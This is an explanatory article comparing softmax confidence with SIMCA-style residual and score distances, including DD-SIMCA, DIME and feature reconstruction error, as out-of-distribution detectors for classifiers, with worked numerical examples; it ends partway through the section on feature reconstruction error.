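# SIMCA residual distances as out-of-distribution detectors, compared with softmax confidence

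## What is a novelty detector for a classifier, and what is the softmax baseline?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", so it gives a label from the list even to an input that belongs to none of the classes. A novelty detector computes a score for each input, compares it with a threshold, and withholds the label when the input seems too unlike the training data. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD). One kind of detector comes from SIMCA (soft independent modelling of class analogy), a method from chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurements. SIMCA models each known class separately and rejects a sample that lies too far from every model. Researchers usually compare detectors for neural networks with a much simpler baseline, softmax confidence, which is the probability that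 the network gives to its top label.

In plankton surveys, for example, an underwater camera photographs whatever drifts past, and a network sorts the pictures into known groups. *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks* describes such a system, which gave debris, camera artefacts and unidentifiable objects one of the known labels, sometimes with extreme confidence and sometimes with scores close to random. Adding classes for debris helped only with the kinds of debris the engineers had thought to include.

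*Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) tested classifiers on three plankton image collections. The classifiers labelled 96% to 98% of images from known classes correctly. On images from unknown classes, their average confidence was between 0.71 and 0.82, and between 28% and 50% of those images scored above 0.90. The classifiers put most images from each unknown group into one or a few known groups, so a water sample full of bivalves produced an inflated count of gastropods.

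The same thing can happen wherever the list of classes is incomplete. SpeciesNet, which identifies animals in camera-trap photographs, covers about 2,000 species and cannot identify any others, as *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) points out. In medicine, *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns of rare cases in which a classifier gives a high-confidence diagnosis for a tumour type outside its training data.

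Every novelty detector trades catching unfamiliar samples against wrongly rejecting familiar ones. In a small experiment in *Classification Under Open Set Conditions*, Mahynski (2024) trained a classifier on two species of iris, setosa and virginica, and left out a third, versicolor. The classifier labeled nearly all the versicolor flowers as virginica. With an outlier detector placed in front of it, the combination rejected 37 of 40 versicolor flowers. It also rejected 12 of the 80 flowers from the two known species, because Mahynski had set the detector to discard 15% of its training data.

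### From features to softmax confidence

A neural network classifier works in two stages. Its earlier layers turn the input $x$ into a vector of numbers $h(x)$, the features. The last layer then computes one raw score for each class $k$, the logit, from a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and softmax confidence is the largest of them:

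$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad c(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A classifier of cats, dogs and horses might compute the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat" and the confidence is 0.67. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the photograph.

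Subtracting 10 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A photograph that scores badly on every class can therefore get the same confidence as one that scores well on every class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes softmax probabilities as relative scores among the known classes, which do not necessarily measure whether the input belongs to any of them.

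### The baseline of 2016

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made softmax confidence the standard baseline. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper also coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and set the pattern for testing it, which is to train a classifier on one public dataset and then feed it images from another.

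Hendrycks and Gimpel started from the observation that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Its confidence is therefore misleading if read as the probability of being right. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns a modest change in a logit into a large change in probability. In the example above, raising the cat logit from 2 to 4 lifts the confidence from 0.67 to 0.94.

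They observed that softmax confidence can still be useful for ranking inputs. A randomly chosen digit scored even higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90 times in 100. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a CIFAR-10 image scored higher than a photograph of an unrelated scene 95 times in 100. Misclassified images also tended to score lower than correctly classified ones. Detection depends on how an input's confidence compares with that of ordinary known inputs, so the threshold can be set at 0.98 as easily as at 0.5.

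The method takes almost no extra work because the classifier already computes its softmax output. Users have to choose a threshold, but they don't have to retrain the classifier, fit a second model or collect examples of novel inputs. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, report that they often see softmax confidence used in deployed systems for this reason.

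The softmax baseline was not always reliable, even in early tests. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and tested it on weblogs, the ranking was right only 61 times in 100, where chance would give 50, and the average confidence on the weblogs was 93%. They called these examples atypically close to the training data. Part of the problem may be the features the classifier uses. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* gives the example of a classifier of jungle, desert and snow that keeps only the average colour of each image, so it can't tell a white house from a snowy scene. Confidence can also grow with distance from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a common type of network almost always gives high confidence far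 from its training data.

In their 2016 paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested an alternative to the softmax baseline. They attached a decoder to the classifier to reconstruct the input from the network's internal activations, and trained a small extra module to tell clean inputs from artificially corrupted ones. On a speech task where softmax confidence ranked pairs correctly 80% of the time on average, the module reached 97%. Unlike the baseline, the module needed training on examples of abnormal inputs. They also suggested that later work measure whether an input lies unusually far from others of the same predicted class, which is similar to what SIMCA does.

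### What the detector should flag

"Unlike the training data" covers several events, and a detector that is good at one may be poor at another. A new class may appear. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the example of a classifier of apes and bears that receives a picture of a meerkat. A known class may also look different, as when the apes are of a breed missing from the training set or the camera is out of focus. Or the classifier may mislabel an ordinary picture, such as calling a bear an ape. Surveys such as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) call the appearance of new classes semantic shift and changes in how known classes look covariate shift.

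Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence for new classes and for ordinary misclassifications. (Some of their tests were really closer to changed appearance, such as speech with street noise mixed in.)

Researchers disagree about what a detector should do when a known class changes its appearance. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* says that a system trained on daylight photographs should not reject infrared pictures taken at night, because the animals are still known species. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) agrees that the classes may be familiar at night but still argues for a warning, since the classifier's performance could be expected to drop. It recommends one detector for new classes and another for changed conditions. Jaeger and colleagues would decide by whether the classifier gets the input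 wrong. That test seems sensible when the purpose is to prevent bad labels, since rejecting a blurred picture of a dog that the classifier labels correctly only discards a correct label.

Softmax confidence does well by that test. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with more elaborate scores on ordinary test images, images with changed appearances and images of new classes, and found that it performed best overall. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score based on whether the predicted label stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. Across 201 evaluations, this score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors on clean images in every family of models, and each small change required an extra pass through the network.

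New classes are a harder case for the softmax baseline, because doubt about which label is right differs from doubt about whether any label is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. A classifier can also be unsure about images from classes it was trained on. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from more than one class, and networks are rightly unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that scores based on this kind of uncertainty correctly separated such photographs from novel ones only about 60 times in 100.

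### How to score a detector

The chance that a random novel input scores as more novel than a random known one has a name, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The other common measure, FPR95, fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, and then counts the share of novel inputs that it wrongly accepts. Lower is better. Suppose a detector scores ten inputs by softmax confidence:

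| Inputs | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| Six known | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.80, 0.62 |
| Four novel | 0.93, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |

The known input has the higher confidence in 21 of the 24 possible pairs of one known and one novel input, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 87.5%. In the other three pairs, the novel input at 0.93 scores above the known inputs at 0.80 and 0.62, and the novel input at 0.70 scores above the known input at 0.62. For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of six known inputs means accepting all six, which requires a threshold of 0.62. Two of the four novel inputs also pass at that threshold, so FPR95 is 50%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore still accept half the novel inputs. Here, this is largely because one familiar but hard picture lowers the threshold.

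Papers differ on which inputs count as positive when they define FPR95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, treats novel inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of known inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. In the table, that would be two of the six known inputs, or 33%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

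Results also depend heavily on how closely the novel inputs resemble the known classes. Near-OOD inputs resemble them closely, and far-OOD inputs hardly at all. For the classifier of apes and bears, Jaeger and colleagues count a meerkat as near and a photograph of a house number as far. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, separates the two by content, so that near-OOD data differ only in class while far-OOD data also differ obviously in style. This distinction is hard to make with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel datasets used with ImageNet by how difficult they were for detectors in practice.

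Zhang and colleagues tested softmax confidence on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard network, and measured an AUROC of 76% on near-OOD inputs and 85% on far-OOD inputs. Far-OOD inputs are not always easier to detect, however. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, softmax confidence scored 80% on near-OOD inputs and 78% on far-OOD inputs.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, collected published AUROCs for the softmax baseline ranging from 75% to 99%, and noted that methods built specially to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. The baseline looks worse when measured by FPR95, which depends heavily on the datasets used. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and found an average FPR95 above 60% for softmax confidence and similar scores computed from the logits, so most novel inputs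 were accepted at that threshold. FPR95 is lower on easier tests. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports 34.7% for the baseline, and 4.3% after rescaling the logits and slightly altering each input.

### Principal components and the residual

The alternative to softmax confidence uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising data with many dimensions. If a few hundred points hang in a room, nearly all of them close to a tilted sheet of glass, PCA places the origin at their centre and finds the direction in which they spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. The first two directions span the sheet, which is called the principal subspace. PCA thus splits each point into a position on the sheet and a perpendicular offset from it, which is small for most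 of these points. If $v$ is a point measured from the centre and the columns of $U$ are unit vectors along the first two directions, then $UU^\top v$ is the nearest point on the sheet and $\lVert v - UU^\top v \rVert$ is the distance to it. A new point can be far from the sheet even when its nearest point on the sheet is near the middle. The same method applies to network features, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of three.

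The residual approach measures how far an input's features lie from the principal subspace of the training features, as Sjögren and Trygg did for neural networks. It does not use the gaps between logits, so a large distance counts as a sign of novelty even when the classifier assigns one label a high probability.

There is less reason to expect a SIMCA residual distance to catch ordinary misclassifications, since a bear that resembles an ape may have typical features. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tested a closely related measure, the reconstruction error from kernel PCA, which can fit a curved surface instead of a flat one. It detected a classifier's mistakes with an AUROC of 68% to 75%, well below that of softmax confidence.

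## How does SIMCA accept or reject a sample?

Svante Wold introduced SIMCA in 1976 and described it further with Michael Sjöström in a 1977 book chapter. Vitale, Cocchi and colleagues (2023), in *Class modelling by soft independent modelling of class analogy*, call it the first class-modelling method in the literature. A class-modelling method describes each class separately, using only samples of that class. Strani, Cocchi and colleagues (2025), in *One class classification (class modelling)*, reviewed about 160 class-modelling articles from the previous five years, most of them about food, and found that SIMCA was still used much more often than any other class-modelling method.

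Many of these articles deal with authentication, such as checking that a bottle sold as olive oil contains only olive oil. A spectrometer measures how the oil responds to light at hundreds of wavelengths, and these measurements form a vector for each bottle. The laboratory may have only a few dozen genuine bottles. Thirty bottles span at most 29 dimensions around their mean, so they contain no information about how genuine oil varies in the other directions of a 500-dimensional space. SIMCA therefore describes the class of genuine oils by only the few directions in which it varies most.

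The laboratory also can't collect a representative set of fakes, but a class model can be built from genuine bottles alone. Strani and colleagues consider separating "authentic" from "everything else" an ill-posed problem, because fakes have little in common and the next one may contain an adulterant that nobody has tested for.

### From training samples to two distances

An analyst builds and uses a SIMCA model in five steps:

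1. Take the training samples of one class and subtract their mean, $\bar{x}$, from each of them.
2. Run PCA on the centred samples and keep the first $A$ components.
3. Choose $A$ by cross-validation: hold out part of the class, fit the model to the rest, count how many held-out samples it accepts, and repeat with other parts and other values of $A$.
4. Project a new sample onto the class's principal subspace, then compute its distance to the subspace and its distance from the class centre within the subspace.
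5. Accept the sample if these distances are within the limits for the class.

The analyst repeats the procedure for every known class, and each class can have a different number of components.

If the columns of $U$ are unit vectors along the components of one class, the two squared distances of a new sample $x$ are

$$t = U^\top (x-\bar{x}), \qquad q = \lVert x-\bar{x}-Ut \rVert^2, \qquad h = \sum_{a=1}^{A} \frac{t_a^2}{\lambda_a}$$

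The score $t_a$ is the sample's position along component $a$, and $\lambda_a$ is the variance of the training samples along that component. The squared residual distance is $q$. The squared score distance $h$ measures how unusual the sample's position within the subspace is, allowing for the fact that the class varies more along some components than others. (Papers differ on whether "orthogonal distance" means the residual distance or its square. The formulas below use the squares.)

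Suppose that a class has three variables and its mean is at 0. Its single component runs along the first axis with variance 4, and its residual variance is 0.01 in each of the other two directions. Three new samples have these distances:

| Sample | Squared residual distance $q$ | Squared score distance $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 2.25 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (9, 0, 0) | 0 | 20.25 |

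Of the three samples, (1, 0.5, 0) is the closest to the class centre in straight-line distance, but it has the largest residual because it is five standard deviations out in a direction in which the class hardly varies. The sample (9, 0, 0) has zero residual because it lies exactly on the class's axis, though much further along it than class members normally lie.

### Wold's F-test

SIMCA's variants differ mainly in how they set the limits. Wold's original rule uses only the residual. It divides the new sample's residual variance by the average residual variance of the training samples:

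$$F = \frac{q/(J-A)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \,\big/\, \big[(J-A)(N-A-1)\big]}$$

Here $J$ is the number of variables, $N$ is the number of training samples, and $q_i$ is the squared residual distance of training sample $i$. The rule accepts the new sample if the ratio is below a critical value from the F distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent estimates of the same variance. *Robust classification in high dimensions based on the SIMCA Method* (Vanden Branden and Hubert, 2005) uses the 95% quantile with $J-A$ and $(J-A)(N-A-1)$ degrees of freedom, so the rule should accept about 95% of genuine members.

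With 50 training samples in the example, the critical value is 3.09. The sample (3, 0.1, 0.1) has a ratio of 1 and passes, while (1, 0.5, 0) has a ratio of 12.5 and fails. The sample (9, 0, 0) has a ratio of 0, so the original rule accepts it even though it is four and a half standard deviations from the class centre.

Wold soon closed this gap by drawing a box around the training scores. Along each component, the box usually extends one standard deviation beyond the smallest and largest training scores. A sample that projects outside the box gets an extra distance, which the F-test combines with the residual. If the training scores in the example ran from −5 to 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the box would end at 7, and (9, 0, 0) would lie 2 units outside.

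Spectral data usually have more variables than samples, which creates a problem with the degrees of freedom. Mahynski (2023), in *Soft Independent Modeling of Class Analogies (SIMCA)*, notes that $J-A$ is valid only when there are more samples than variables, and that $N-1-A$ should otherwise replace it. The change cancels out of the ratio but alters the critical value. For 20 training spectra with 500 wavelengths and three components, $J-A$ is 497 and $N-1-A$ is 16, which give critical values of about 1.11 and 1.68. A sample with 1.4 times the average residual variance of the class would therefore be rejected using $J-A$ but accepted using $N-1-A$. Mahynski adds that the correction hardly matters if the analyst tunes the critical value by experiment.

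Commercial packages still include Wold's rule, sometimes under another name, but Vitale and colleagues write that analysts now seldom use it.

### The Jackson–Mudholkar limit

Jackson and Mudholkar published another limit for the residual in 1979. It uses the variances of the components that the model leaves out. The squared residual distance is a sum of squares along these directions, so its distribution has a long right tail whose shape depends on how the leftover variance divides among them. The formula starts from three sums over the discarded components:

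$$\theta_k = \sum_{a>A} \lambda_a^k \quad (k=1,2,3), \qquad r = 1-\frac{2\theta_1\theta_3}{3\theta_2^2}$$

Raising $q$ to the power $r$ makes its distribution roughly normal. The limit then follows from the normal quantile $z$, which is 1.645 for 95%:

$$q_{\text{crit}} = \theta_1\left[1+\frac{z\sqrt{2\theta_2 r^2}}{\theta_1}+\frac{\theta_2 r(r-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/r}$$

In the example, the two discarded directions each have variance 0.01, so $\theta_1$ is 0.02, $\theta_2$ is 0.0002, $\theta_3$ is 0.000002 and $r$ is 1/3. The limit is 0.0594, close to the exact value of 0.0599 for normally distributed residuals. The sample (3, 0.1, 0.1) has a residual of 0.02, well below the limit, and (1, 0.5, 0) has a residual of 0.25, far above it.

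This limit covers only the residual, so the analyst needs another for the score distance. With one component and normally distributed scores whose variance is known exactly, 95% of class members have $h$ below 3.84. The sample (3, 0.1, 0.1) passes again, with $h = 2.25$, but (9, 0, 0) now fails, with $h = 20.25$.

Applying two limits raises the number of false rejections. If each rejects 5% of genuine members and the two distances are independent, together they reject 9.75%. *Optimizing the soft independent modeling of class analogy (SIMCA)* (Avohou, Sacré and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual correction, setting each limit at the square root of 95%, or about 97.5%. Another common rule divides each squared distance by its own limit, squares the two results, and accepts the sample if they add up to 2 or less. Vitale and colleagues note that this rule can accept a sample that exceeds one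 limit if it is far below the other.

### Data-driven SIMCA

Alexey Pomerantsev and Oxana Rodionova developed data-driven SIMCA (DD-SIMCA), which combines the two distances in one test and estimates their distributions from the training samples. In *Efficient tools for principal component analysis of complex data*, Rodionova, Kucheryavskiy and Pomerantsev (2021) treat each squared distance as approximately a scaled chi-square variable. A chi-square variable is a sum of squared independent standard normal values, and its degrees of freedom are the number of terms.

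The method takes the means $q_0$ and $h_0$ of the training distances and their variances $s_q^2$ and $s_h^2$, and computes

$$N_q = \frac{2q_0^2}{s_q^2}, \qquad N_h = \frac{2h_0^2}{s_h^2}, \qquad f = N_q\frac{q}{q_0} + N_h\frac{h}{h_0}$$

$N_q$ and $N_h$ are the estimated degrees of freedom. The full distance $f$ should follow a chi-square distribution with $N_q+N_h$ degrees of freedom. The method accepts a sample if $f$ is below the chosen quantile of that distribution. A distance that varies little around its mean among the training samples gets more degrees of freedom, so the same relative increase in it adds more to $f$.

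If the example class is normally distributed, $q_0$ is 0.02, $h_0$ is 1, $N_q$ is 2 and $N_h$ is 1. The full distance is therefore $100q+h$, and the 95% limit for three degrees of freedom is 7.81. The sample (3, 0.1, 0.1) scores 4.25 and is accepted. The samples (1, 0.5, 0) and (9, 0, 0) are rejected. The first scores 25.25, nearly all from the residual distance, and the second scores 20.25, all from the score distance.

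Combining the distances changes some decisions near the boundary. The sample (5, 0, 0) has an $h$ of 6.25, so it fails a separate score limit of 3.84, but the combined rule accepts it because its full distance is also only 6.25. The sample (3.8, 0.2, 0.1) is just inside both separate limits, with a $q$ of 0.05 and an $h$ of 3.61. Its full distance is 8.61, so the combined rule rejects it for being moderately unusual in both ways.

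DD-SIMCA also has a higher limit, the outlier limit, for cleaning the training set. In a set of 80 genuine samples, about four should exceed a 95% limit by chance. Rodionova and colleagues call these samples extremes and leave them in. The outlier limit accounts for the number of samples, so that a clean set has only a small chance, such as 1%, of containing any sample beyond it. In the example, the outlier limit for 50 training samples would be about 19.6.

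A good deal of free software now implements the method. *Data Driven SIMCA* (2026), a page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes an implementation released on January 1, 2026. The page refers users to a 2024 tutorial by Kucheryavskiy, Rodionova and Pomerantsev that works through the same examples in a web application.

The choice among these rules matters most when training data are scarce. Vitale and colleagues compared four modern variants, including DD-SIMCA, on two datasets. One had 20 infrared spectra of an Italian craft beer, Birra Reale, and 40 of other beers. The other had 52 measurements of light intensity and shape for each of 3,035 bacterial cells in five classes. They split each dataset at random 300 times, training on 70% and testing on the rest. The variants' results differed visibly on the beers but were almost indistinguishable on the cells.

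The relative weight of the two distances can matter more. Vanden Branden and Hubert simulated three classes in 500 dimensions. They divided each distance by its cut-off and assigned each test sample to the class with the smallest weighted sum of the two. With ordinary PCA, the score distance alone misclassified 53% of samples, and the residual distance alone misclassified 17%. The best combination they tried, a weighted sum of squares with a weight of 0.2 on the residual distance and 0.8 on the score distance, misclassified 5.6%. Every test sample came from one of the three known classes, so the experiment did not test how well the distances reject samples from new classes.

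### One class, several or none

Because each class has its own model and limits, a sample can pass the test for one class, several or none. Vanden Branden and Hubert take "soft" in the method's name to mean this. Vitale and colleagues instead take it to mean that SIMCA makes no prior assumption about how the data are distributed. That description fits the PCA step better than the limits, most of which assume some distribution. Strani and colleagues note that the usual score distance implicitly assumes normally distributed scores, which can be a poor fit for a very mixed class or one with an irregular boundary.

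Analysts often show the results for two classes on a Coomans plot. One axis shows each sample's distance from the first class model, the other shows its distance from the second, and a line across each axis marks the acceptance limit for that class. The two lines divide the plot into four areas, for samples that fit only the first class, only the second, both or neither.

When SIMCA accepts a sample into several classes, the measurements may not separate those classes. Vanden Branden and Hubert used Wold's F-test to try to tell three types of forest apart from the magnesium, potassium and sodium levels in soil from 58 pits in a New Hampshire forest. The test accepted 48 of the 58 samples into all three classes. The classes overlap strongly, and a few extreme samples had also inflated the class models.

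An analyst can force a single answer by choosing the class with the smallest distance, as Vanden Branden and Hubert did in their simulation. Every sample then gets a label, even one far from every class. Vitale and colleagues warn that forcing an answer this way loses much of the method's flexibility. They also advise against fitting a model to a single "other" class of all foreign samples, since these samples don't form a real class and a model of the available ones will be biased.

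### Rigorous and compliant tuning

The number of components strongly affects which samples pass, because each added component moves some variation out of the residual and into the scores. If the analyst in the example also kept the second axis as a component, the residual of (1, 0.5, 0) would fall from 0.25 to 0, and Wold's original rule would accept the sample. Its squared score distance would rise to 25.25, so a rule that uses both distances would still reject it.

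Chemometricians tune the model in one of two ways. Rigorous tuning uses only samples of the target class. The analyst fixes the share of genuine members that the model should accept, say 95%, and chooses the largest number of components for which its acceptance rate in cross-validation is closest to that figure. This acceptance rate is the model's sensitivity. Compliant tuning also uses samples from other classes, and looks for a good balance between sensitivity and specificity, the share of foreign samples that the model rejects. The usual measure of balance is efficiency, the geometric mean of the two:

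$$\text{efficiency} = \sqrt{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}}$$

A model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% has an efficiency of 75%. A model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% has an efficiency of 87%, so compliant tuning would select it, although it rejects three times as many genuine samples. Some versions of compliant tuning adjust the acceptance limit together with the number of components, which can help when classes overlap.

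In the beer and cell experiments, compliant tuning gave higher efficiency. Vitale and colleagues explain that this was mainly because the tuning and test data contained the same foreign classes. If later foreign samples are of other kinds, compliant tuning may be biased and do worse than rigorous tuning. Rigorous tuning avoids this bias but gives no estimate of how many foreign samples the model will wrongly accept. It seems the fairer test for detecting unknown classes, since the goal is to reject kinds of samples that were unavailable when the model was built.

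In the articles that Strani and colleagues reviewed, the criterion for choosing the number of components was very often missing, unclear or wrong. One mistake is to choose the number that gives the best results on the final test set, which makes those results look better than they should. Other authors chose the number by how much variance the components explain or how well they reconstruct the data, but neither directly measures how well the model accepts or rejects samples.

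Rodionova and colleagues point out that choosing the number of components is also somewhat circular, because an analyst needs the right number to interpret the distances but needs the distances to see how complex the data are. They suggest plotting $N_q$ against the number of components. $N_q$ stays low while the residuals still contain structure, because their values depend on each other, and rises once the components have captured that structure and only noise is left. In simulated spectra with six underlying components and varying amounts of noise, the plot followed the number of components that could still be distinguished from the noise.

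### Outliers in the training set

A few bad training samples can damage a SIMCA model in two ways. They can pull the principal subspace towards themselves, because PCA finds directions of large variance and an extreme sample adds a lot of variance. They can also inflate the averages and variances used to set the acceptance limits. In both cases, the model becomes too likely to accept samples like the bad ones.

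Vanden Branden and Hubert proposed a robust version, RSIMCA, to deal with both. It measures how far each training sample lies from the bulk of its class, using estimates of centre and spread that extreme values barely affect, and fits the subspace to the least outlying half to three-quarters of the samples. It also computes the cut-offs from robust estimates. In their simulation, they replaced 10% of each training class with outliers off the principal subspace. The lowest error rate for ordinary PCA rose from 5.6% to 13.5%, while RSIMCA's stayed at 6.1%. When the outliers in all three classes came from one shared group, the lowest rates were 18.6% for ordinary PCA and 6.7% for RSIMCA.

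Their 1,096 spectra of three cultivars of the same fruit are a real laboratory example of this. For one cultivar, the robust model showed 180 of the 500 spectra as a separate cluster, which the authors traced to a different illumination system. In the ordinary model, the cluster was close to the regular samples and hard to see, because the principal components had shifted to fit it.

DD-SIMCA has a simpler robust option, which replaces the mean and variance of the training distances with their median and interquartile range. Rodionova and colleagues added six moderate outliers to a training set of 80 simulated spectra. The ordinary estimates missed some of them, while the robust estimates caught all six and marked four other samples as extremes, the expected 5% of 80. This option corrects the limits but leaves the PCA unchanged, so it offers less protection when outliers have tilted the subspace.

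### When a 95% limit accepts fewer than 95%

Even with clean training data, a model with a nominal 95% limit may accept far fewer than 95% of genuine samples. Avohou and colleagues call this undercoverage and attribute it to two causes. First, the distances may not follow the distribution that the method assumes. The Jackson–Mudholkar limit relies on normally distributed data, and normality is hard to verify with a few dozen spectra. DD-SIMCA's scaled chi-square is more flexible but still an approximation. Second, most versions of SIMCA estimate the distribution's parameters from the training set and then treat the estimates as exact.

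A class with one component and normal scores illustrates the size of the second effect. If the mean and variance are known exactly, the 95% limit on $h$ is 3.84. If they are estimated from ten training samples, a formula in Vitale and colleagues' tutorial raises the limit to 5.63 to allow for errors in the estimates. An analyst who still uses 3.84 will on average accept only about 91% of genuine members. With 100 training samples, the corrected limit is 3.98, only slightly above 3.84.

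The usual remedy is to raise the nominal level until the model accepts 95% of held-out samples. Avohou and colleagues object that the nominal level then no longer matches the actual rate, since a model with a stated false rejection rate of 1% may really reject 5%. Their Bayesian alternative tests several skewed distributions on the training distances, selects the best fit, and sets the limit by averaging over plausible parameter values. On food and drug spectra, it gave acceptance rates closer to the nominal level than the standard methods. With small sample sizes, it could also reject more foreign samples than the usual remedy.

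These limits describe the long-run share of genuine samples that a model accepts, not how certain the decision about one bottle is. Strani and colleagues list the uncertainty of individual classifications among the unresolved questions in class modelling.

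## How is the same distance measured inside a neural network?

Each number in a spectrum is the response at the same wavelength in every sample, so an analyst can meaningfully subtract one spectrum from another. But the 200th pixel of a raw photograph may show sky in one picture and a dog's ear in the next, and a small movement of the camera changes thousands of pixels without changing what the picture shows. Sentences are even harder to compare, because they differ in length and the numbers a computer uses for words are arbitrary.

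A network's features are closer to a spectrum, because the network turns every input into a vector of the same length and calculates each position in the same way every time. The classifier also bases its label on these features. Sjögren and Trygg object to putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the network because this adds a second and possibly large model, which may not respond to the kinds of variation that make the classifier fail.

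In *Computer-implemented Method, Computer Program Product And System For Data Analysis*, a patent application for Sartorius, a supplier to the biopharmaceutical industry, the same two researchers explain how they arrived at features (Trygg and Sjoegren, 2020). They start from factory monitoring, where engineers often use partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that predicts an outcome from a low-dimensional subspace of the sensor readings. The engineers check each new reading by its distance from that subspace and its position within it. A deep network passes its input through many nonlinear steps, so its predictions don't come from a subspace of the raw input, and very different inputs can lead to the same output. Trygg and Sjoegren therefore treat a hidden layer's output as if it were the sensor readings.

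### Distance to Modelled Embedding

Sjögren and Trygg call their method Distance to Modelled Embedding (DIME), "embedding" being another word for a feature vector. It fits one subspace to all the training data:

1. Run the training inputs through the finished network and record the feature vector $h(x)$ of each at a chosen layer.
2. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix, and use truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the $k$ perpendicular directions that reproduce the matrix with the smallest squared error. These directions, written as unit vectors, are the columns of $V$.
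3. Choose the smallest $k$ that accounts for 99% of the sum of squares. If $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value, which measures how much of the data lies along direction $i$, the condition is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge 0.99$$

4. For a new input, compute the distance from its features to the subspace:

$$d(x) = \lVert h(x) - VV^\top h(x) \rVert$$

5. Compare this distance with those of a validation set, which consists of known inputs that played no part in the fitting. The final score is the share of validation inputs that lie further away.

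If 20 of 1,000 validation images lie further from the subspace than a new photograph, its score is 0.02, and a detector set to reject the most distant 5% would reject it. Sjögren and Trygg note that the squared distances would follow a chi-square distribution if the features were normally distributed, but say this assumption may be too strong. Percentiles avoid the assumption and much of the undercoverage in SIMCA, because the validation images, like future inputs, were not used to fit the subspace. However, every input beyond the furthest validation image scores zero, so a user who wants to rank very unusual inputs needs the distance.

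Unlike PCA, DIME applies SVD without first subtracting the mean, so its subspace always passes through zero. This can make a 99% rule much looser in DIME than in PCA. Suppose the mean feature vector has length 10 and the features vary around it with a total variance of 4. The average squared length of a feature vector is then 104, of which 100 comes from the mean. Leaving out 1% means leaving out as much as 1.04, which could be a quarter of the variation around the mean.

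The code described in PyPI's *Distance to Modelled Embedding (DIME)* is free to download under the MIT licence. Sartorius also has a US patent with the same title as the application, Trygg and Sjoegren (2024).

### Feature reconstruction error

Three researchers at Intel developed a version that can have a separate subspace for each class. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, introduced it alongside other scores, and Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022), in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, made it the whole method. The per-class procedure is:

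1. Record the features of the training inputs at a chosen layer and sort them by class.
2. Run PCA on each class and keep the directions that hold most of its variance.
3. Map the features of a new input into the subspace, which shortens the vector to a few numbers, and then map those numbers back to a full-length vector.
4. Take the length of the difference between the original vector and the reconstructed one.

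If $T$ is the mapping into the subspace and $T^\dagger$ the mapping back, the feature reconstruction error is

$$\text{FRE}(x) = \lVert h(x) - T^\dagger(T(h(x))) \rVert$$

With ordinary centred PCA, a class with mean $m_c$ and principal directions $U_c$ gives

$$\text{FRE}_c(x) = \lVert (I - U_cU_c^\top)(h(x)-m_c) \rVert$$

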